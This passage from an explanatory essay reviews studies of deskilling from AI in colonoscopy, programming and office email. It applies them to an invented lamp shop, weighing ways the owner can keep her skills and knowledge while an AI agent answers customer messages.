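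Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
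|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement with AI to last after they took the AI away, but neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. The inexperienced doctors' final rate looks a little higher than their first, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the patients and other factors.

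The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because a moderate loss of skill would fit both. The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish estimate was a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, with a plausible range of 11% to 47%. The Norwegian researchers planned their comparison in advance and followed the same doctors for longer, but neither study was randomised, and some of the inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian study did very few examinations in the last phase.

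*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. It is too early to tell experienced people that working beside AI will make them worse at their jobs. Colonoscopy is also a poor model for the lamp shop, because finding a growth on a moving image depends on visual attention, while answering a customer depends mostly on knowing the business.

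### Learning a job the agent already does

The case for concern is stronger for people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to complete two tasks with or without an AI assistant that could write a complete solution on request. The tasks used Trio, a code library new to all of them. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

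The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% difference. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a person most needs to supervise a coding AI. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and probably learned debugging by fixing them. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

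How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four participants had it write all the code. They finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two had it generate the code and then asked questions until they understood it. They took 24 minutes and scored 86%. The groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been better programmers to begin with.

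Shen did this research in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. Anthropic sells coding agents, so the result goes against its commercial interest. It describes the participants as mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The experiment lasted about an hour and tested what people had just learned, so it can't show the effect of a month of ordinary work. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because people don't have to write questions for them.

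They also cite work by Wu and colleagues on writing tasks, including a welcome email and a performance review, which are closer to the lamp shop's work than coding is. People wrote better with AI, but the improvement didn't carry over when they next wrote alone. This shows that they didn't learn from the AI's help, not that they lost an ability they already had.

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people in office and professional jobs, who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. Respondents reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used it, but the survey relies entirely on self-reports. The reduced effort may also be harmless, or even the purpose of the tool, as when someone no longer has to think about how to phrase a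 delivery notice.

In a study cited in *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant helped customer support staff resolve 14% more issues an hour. According to Shen and Tamkin, less experienced workers tend to gain most from such tools. A new assistant at the lamp shop might therefore seem competent within days, and the owner couldn't tell from her output how much she could do without the AI.

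### What the owner gains by not reading

The owner would have learned nothing from much of what she no longer reads. Of the 350 messages the agent archives, 250 come from senders she has listed as automatic. The 300th delivery question of the week adds little to the first 20. She used to read everything because she had no other way to find the messages that mattered.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes a six-month field experiment at 66 large firms that gave randomly chosen workers Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI tool built into programs such as Outlook. Those who used it in more than half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a reduction of 31%. The average saving among everyone who received access, including those who hardly used it, was 1.3 hours. That average is the better guide for an employer deciding whether to buy the tool, though a committed user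 might save closer to 3.6 hours.

*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* shows how people saved some of this time. Workers spent an average of three hours a week reading email, and access to Copilot cut that by 12 minutes, partly because they opened fewer messages. They still replied to as many conversations as colleagues without access, and somewhat faster. Microsoft sells Copilot and ran the experiment, but random assignment makes the comparison fairly convincing. The result suggests that workers could leave some email unopened without neglecting people who needed an answer. We can't tell from the number of replies whether they also knew less about what their colleagues and customers were doing.

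Copilot leaves the person in charge of the inbox, so an agent should save more time. In the invented example, the shop's agent saves the owner 40 hours of writing a week, worth $1,200 at $30 an hour. She could use one of those hours to phone five customers, and might learn more from them than from hundreds of delivery questions.

An agent may also detect patterns that no single reader would. If the owner and her assistant split the inbox and ten customers report cracked lamps, each of them may see five complaints and not suspect a problem. A program that counts all ten and compares them with the usual two will find the pattern sooner. Siegler's page in Muse lists the replies he is waiting for before he can continue with other tasks, although he never asked for that. He would otherwise have had to compile the list himself from many threads.

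An owner with good counts could know more about her customers as a group than she did when she read every message. But someone has to choose the categories, and a program that counts complaints, refunds and late parcels won't show that customers want dimmers. She or the agent has to notice that, and to notice it herself she needs to read some messages that nobody selected for her.

### Ways to keep in touch, and what they cost

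Reading takes much less time than writing. At 20 seconds each, the owner could read all 650 customer messages in about 3 hours 37 minutes a week and still leave every routine reply to the agent. Few people would keep that up, but it shows that she can stay informed without giving back most of the time she saved. The table estimates the time needed for four more modest options, again with invented figures.

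| What the shop does | Time | What it mainly preserves |
|---|---|---|
| The owner reads 60 customers' messages at random | 20 minutes a week | Her knowledge of ordinary customers |
| She answers 30 messages by hand, then compares her replies with the agent's | 2 hours 20 minutes a week | Her practice |
| The assistant handles escalations one week in four | About 30 minutes a week in handovers | A second person who can take over |
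| A newcomer answers 100 old messages before supervising the agent | 16 hours 40 minutes, once | The newcomer's ability to judge a reply |

Reading messages at random gives the most benefit for the effort. It adds almost no work if the owner already checks a weekly sample of 60 sent replies, because she reads the customer's message along with each reply. She only has to note what the customer wanted as well as whether the reply was right. If 15 of the week's 600 answered messages were about dimmers, she would see at least one in about 79% of weeks and around six in a month. Software should choose the messages, since an agent asked for "interesting examples" would bring back the distortion she is trying to correct. She could also have three randomly chosen messages printed word for word in each daily summary.

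Reviewing a sample won't reliably catch rare messages. A single report that a lamp's plug gets hot has only a one-in-ten chance of being in the sample, so the reviewer still needs a rule that makes the agent escalate such reports.

Answering by hand follows Bainbridge's suggestion to give operators a short period of manual control in each shift. Software would hold back 30 randomly chosen messages a week, about one in twenty of those the agent would answer. The owner would write her replies before looking at the agent's. Where the two differ, she might find that she used information the agent lacks, such as a new price from a phone call, or that the agent applied a rule she had forgotten.

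Nobody knows whether 30 replies a week would preserve her skill, and the Polish study gives some reason to doubt it. In the later period, the doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies (648 of 1,382) without AI, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If the cause was lost skill, frequent practice didn't prevent it, and if it was workload, the drop isn't evidence that they needed the extra practice. An owner who already answers 50 difficult messages a week could reasonably skip this option, or save it for one morning a month when she switches the agent off and checks that the shop can manage without it.

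Rotation takes little time in a small shop. There are two handovers a month, one to the assistant and one back, and each takes both people half an hour, for a total of two working hours. The owner gains someone who can deal with a difficult customer while she is ill, but she no longer sees a quarter of the escalated messages, and escalated messages are most of what she still reads. The studies of programmers and doctors didn't test rotation, so the case for it rests on common sense about not depending on one person.

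Training newcomers has the best support, from Shen and Tamkin's experiment and from Bainbridge's older argument. Bainbridge warned that the first generation of automated plants relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations couldn't be expected to have. The lamp shop's owner is like those operators. She can spot a wrong price because she spent years quoting prices herself, but an assistant hired next year to approve the agent's replies won't have that experience.

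Bainbridge recommended simulators where real practice is impractical, and the shop can build one from its old mail. The newcomer answers 100 past messages without seeing the replies, at perhaps 8 minutes each, and the owner spends 2 minutes going over each answer with her. She can ask an AI why the returns policy makes an exception for damaged lamps, but she should write the answers herself. The owner can also mix in a few of the agent's past mistakes for her to review. If she approves the mistaken $45 price for a lamp with the current price list open in front of her, she needs more practice before she supervises the agent.
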